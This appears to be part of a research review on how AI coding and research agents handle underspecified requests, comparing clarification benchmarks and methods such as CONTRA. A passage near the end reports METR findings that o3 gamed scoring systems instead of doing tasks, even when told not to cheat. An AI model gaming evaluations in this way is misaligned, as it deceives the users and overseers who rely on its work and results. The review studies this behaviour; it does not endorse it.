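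GPT5-Coder did best of the eleven agents tested, recovering 95% of the missing conditions in an average of 1.5 turns each. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and took 2.4 turns. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder often asked about one thing, waited for the answer and only then identified something else it needed. A low number of turns can also mean that an agent stopped asking early, because the average includes only the conditions it recovered. The coding tool Aider, running GPT-5, took 1.6 turns but recovered only 40%.

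Vague terms such as "clean up" caused the most trouble for most agents. A request with a vague term, such as "speed it up", can look complete, whereas a missing condition is noticeable.

In a separate test, GPT-4o solved 89% of the clarified problems and 9% of the ambiguous ones. The difference is this large mainly because the researchers had removed so much essential information. A person given a problem with no stated goal would do badly too, and everyday requests usually leave out less.

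### Which questions are worth asking

An agent that asks about everything would recover more missing requirements but annoy its users. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose asking only if the answer would change what the program does. Their method first has a model list possible questions and drop any that the request already answers or that don't concern the program's required behaviour. For each remaining question, the model writes two plausible answers and three programs based on each answer. The method runs all six programs on the same seven or more inputs. It accepts an output for an answer only if at least two of that answer's three programs agree, so that a bug in one program has less influence. It keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.

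In the caching example, it would help to ask the developer, "Can the report leave out sales from the past hour?" Suppose the report shows a total of $5,000, someone then records a $100 sale, and the program requests the report again. If the developer answers yes, the programs can return the stored total of $5,000, but if not, they must return $5,100.

By contrast, the agent might ask whether to store the copy in a dictionary or an object attribute. Both versions return the same totals, so the method drops the question and the agent decides for itself.

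Fang and colleagues tested the method with four models on programming problems that came with a list of key questions. Each agent could ask at most five questions per problem. The averages were:

| Method | Questions asked that matched a key question | Key questions covered |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself | 42% | 19% |
| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, asks a question when several programs written for the same request behave differently. This produces many needless questions because programs can also differ when one of them has a bug. CONTRA covered about twice as many key questions as the models did when they decided for themselves, at about the same precision, but it still missed more than 60%. A language model matched the questions against the list of key questions, so a sensible question missing from the list counted as unnecessary.

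CONTRA also misses some of what the developer in the caching example cared about. It compares only outputs, so it would discard questions that don't affect the report's totals. One such question is whether the first call must be fast or only repeat calls. Another is whether to separate the caching code from the code that builds the report, which would make both easier to read. CONTRA can therefore help an agent find behaviour that a request left open, but not qualities that don't show up in the outputs, such as readability.

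### Unmentioned needs and late requirements

Users sometimes expect an agent to infer a need without asking. *Everyday Bench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 77 tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips, with scoring rules that include needs the user doesn't mention. Someone moving from Florida to Minnesota, for example, would need advice on preparing for cold weather.

In one task, a user wants to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, for short-term rentals and asks for a quick check of the market. The plan fails if local rules prohibit short-term rentals of whole homes, however good the market is. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property would have to be legally eligible but did not check the rules.

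The best agents, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and with Fable 5.1, each passed 55% of the tasks. In four high-scoring set-ups, agents lost points on 16.5 of every 100 scored parts because they missed an implicit need, compared with 22.3 in six cheaper set-ups. Both groups lost more points through poor research than through missed needs. The task writers supplied the implicit needs, and a real buyer might already know the rental rules.

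*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies requirements that a user states only as the work proceeds. Its simulated users include a shop owner who can't install software, and a first-time contributor who asks the agent to explain a fix and report accurately how it tested the change. An agent passes only if it completes the original coding task and meets every added requirement. GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 48% on 100 tasks.

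They then varied the set-up with a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna. It passed 19% of the tasks when it received the requirements in stages and 20% when it received them all in the first message. Without the user profile and the added requirements, it passed 45%. Late disclosure therefore seems to have caused little of the difficulty, although a single run of 100 tasks could miss a moderate effect. Many of the added requirements also concern explanations, test reports or the handover of finished work, which an agent can often deal with late. A requirement that affects the program's design could lead to much more rework if the agent learned of it at the end.

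The fall from 45% to 19% probably overstates how hard the added requirements are. The researchers looked for tasks that GPT-6 Luna could solve in the original form but failed with the added requirements. Using the same model for the comparison would make the difference larger than on tasks chosen without this filter.

### Simulated users who already know what they want

In all these experiments, the right answer exists before the agent starts. The client in SWE-Clar has complete requirements, the user in ClarEval follows a script, and CONTRA's test problems come with questions and answers. The requirements in PersonaCodeBench appear gradually, but the researchers fixed them in advance. In EverydayBench and the study by Yang and colleagues, the scoring rules set the right answer. These experiments can therefore measure how well an agent guesses or draws out an unstated goal, but not how well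 it helps someone who hasn't formed one.

Suppose the developer in the caching example had never considered how old the figures could be. A real developer might answer the agent's question with "I'm not sure" or make up a limit on the spot. A simulated client would immediately give the correct limit. It could also put every standard into words, unlike a programmer who recognises tangled code but can't state a rule against it.

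Researchers can remove evidence of unformed goals when they build such tasks. When a real client in the SWE-Clar data changed a requirement during the project, the researchers used the final version. They also left out design jobs that would be hard to judge objectively, where people may be most likely to need to see something before deciding what they want.

In the original conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements that clients added after the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, which supports asking early. Some of the later requirements may have been old ones that nobody had asked about, and others may have formed when the client saw part of the work. The simulated client has all of its requirements from the beginning.

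In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users that behave more like people whose wishes develop. They used 89 recorded sessions with coding agents to work out what each user had wanted, what had prompted each wish and what had led the user to drop it. For instance, a failing test might prompt one request, and a fact reported by the agent another. When a different agent works on the same task, the simulated user raises each wish only after its conditions are met.

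A simpler simulator had the same list of wishes but not these conditions. In 77.5% of sessions, it asked for something earlier than the real user had, compared with 33.1% for SWE-WhatIf. A simulated user with a complete list can make an agent's work too easy by giving away requirements early. But SWE-WhatIf takes every wish from the original recording, so it can't reproduce criteria drift caused by a draft that the real user never saw.

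To test that, researchers would need real people or a good theory of how their preferences form. They could more easily test tacit standards by simulating a user who can accept or reject drafts but cannot explain why. The agent would have to learn the standard from examples.

### Knowing the goal and acting on it

Asking the user about the goal helps only if the agent doesn't already know it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tasks in which OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scoring system instead of doing the work. METR asked the model 10 times whether one such plan matched what the user intended, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions did match the user's intent.

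METR asked the question after the model had produced its plan, so the answers show that the model could recognise the mismatch when asked, but not that it had considered the user's wishes while planning. METR also suggests that models may treat such tasks as games in which finding an unusual solution is part of the challenge.

In an experiment by METR, stating the goal more clearly made little difference. METR ran o3 on one task 20 times with each of several prompts, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) reprints the results. With the original prompt, o3 planned to game the task in 80% of runs. It did so in 95% of runs when asked to use methods the designer had probably intended, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 70% when asked not to reward hack. These differences could be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 20 runs.

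Luo and colleagues' results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that newer models may be much better at this. But models can also know something relevant and fail to act on it without gaming anything.

In EverydayBench's analysis of missed needs, Huang and colleagues used a language model to search each agent's working record for the point missing from its answer. In one task, a user wanted wage figures for machine-learning engineers and suggested using the official figures for software developers as a stand-in. GPT-6.1 Sol found that those figures also cover software testers, but left this out of its table and summary.

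| Points lost for a missed need, per 100 scored parts | High-scoring set-ups | Cheaper set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never looked into the need | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| The agent looked into it but did not report it properly | 9.0 | 9.6 |

The stronger agents overlooked fewer needs, but they were hardly better at reporting what they found. GPT-6.1 Sol gained no obvious advantage by leaving out the warning about testers, so it probably omitted the warning by mistake when writing up the results.

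SWE-Clar uses another method to separate what an agent knows from what it does. After the agent finishes questioning the client, one copy of it builds the software and another answers questions about the requirements. For 6–8% of the requirements, depending on the model, the answer was correct but the software failed the corresponding tests. In these cases the agent may have lacked the skill to build that part or forgotten about it while working, and another question to the client would not have helped with either problem.

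In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. Anthropic asks its Claude models, in a constitution published in 2026, to avoid reading instructions too literally or too loosely and to pay attention to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. These are aims that a model may not meet. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec almost a year before it released o3.

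### A question first or a quick draft

The same documents give advice on when to ask. The Model Spec says a model should usually try the task and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear. Anthropic's constitution notes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It suggests that Claude look for ways to ask a question while continuing to work, or make its choices easy to see and reverse. It says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

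Whether to ask or infer depends partly on how much time a question takes. Suppose it takes two minutes of a developer's time, including the time to return to other work, and a wrong guess takes 30 minutes to find and correct. A question that would prevent the wrong guess is then worth asking if the chance of guessing wrong is above 2/30, or about 7%.

Needless questions take up the developer's time. An agent with CONTRA's average precision of 45% asks about 2.2 questions for every key one, which takes 4.4 minutes of the developer's time. With ClarifyGPT's 17%, it asks about six, which takes 12 minutes. If the agent would otherwise guess wrong half the time, each key question saves an average of 15 minutes, so both methods save time overall. If it would guess wrong only 20% of the time, the saving falls to six minutes and only CONTRA still does, so an agent that guesses better needs to be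 more selective about what it asks.

The minutes in this calculation are invented, and the clarification benchmarks don't provide real figures because a simulated user loses no time. The time lost to a question also depends on whether anyone is available to answer it. An agent that works overnight and stops at its first question may waste the whole night. Putting several questions in one message before starting, as GPT5-Coder tended to do, reduces this risk. However, the agent may have to read much of the code before it knows what to ask. For instance, it would have no reason to ask about invoices until it found that the billing module used the report.

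A quick draft can help when a question can't, because a developer who has no view on how a report should look, or can't explain what makes code readable, may still be able to react to an example. Coding agents can also produce drafts quickly. But the draft may anchor the developer's standards, and the developer may not notice faults such as the stale invoices. If the agent then builds further features on the draft, the mistake takes more work to correct. A bare message that verification had failed helped the agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, but somebody had to detect the failure first.

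It therefore seems better to ask the developer directly how old the figures are, since the developer may already know and a draft would not reveal it. For the structure of the code, a draft seems better. None of these experiments compared the two approaches with real users, so these conclusions are based more on reasoning about the cases than on measurement.

An agent can also submit a draft with a list of the assumptions behind it. Fang and colleagues have turned their method into a plugin for Claude Code that reports decisions the developer may want to check. In the caching example, a note that "figures may be up to an hour old" would take a few seconds to read. The developer might then remember the invoices, or consider the age of the figures for the first time.
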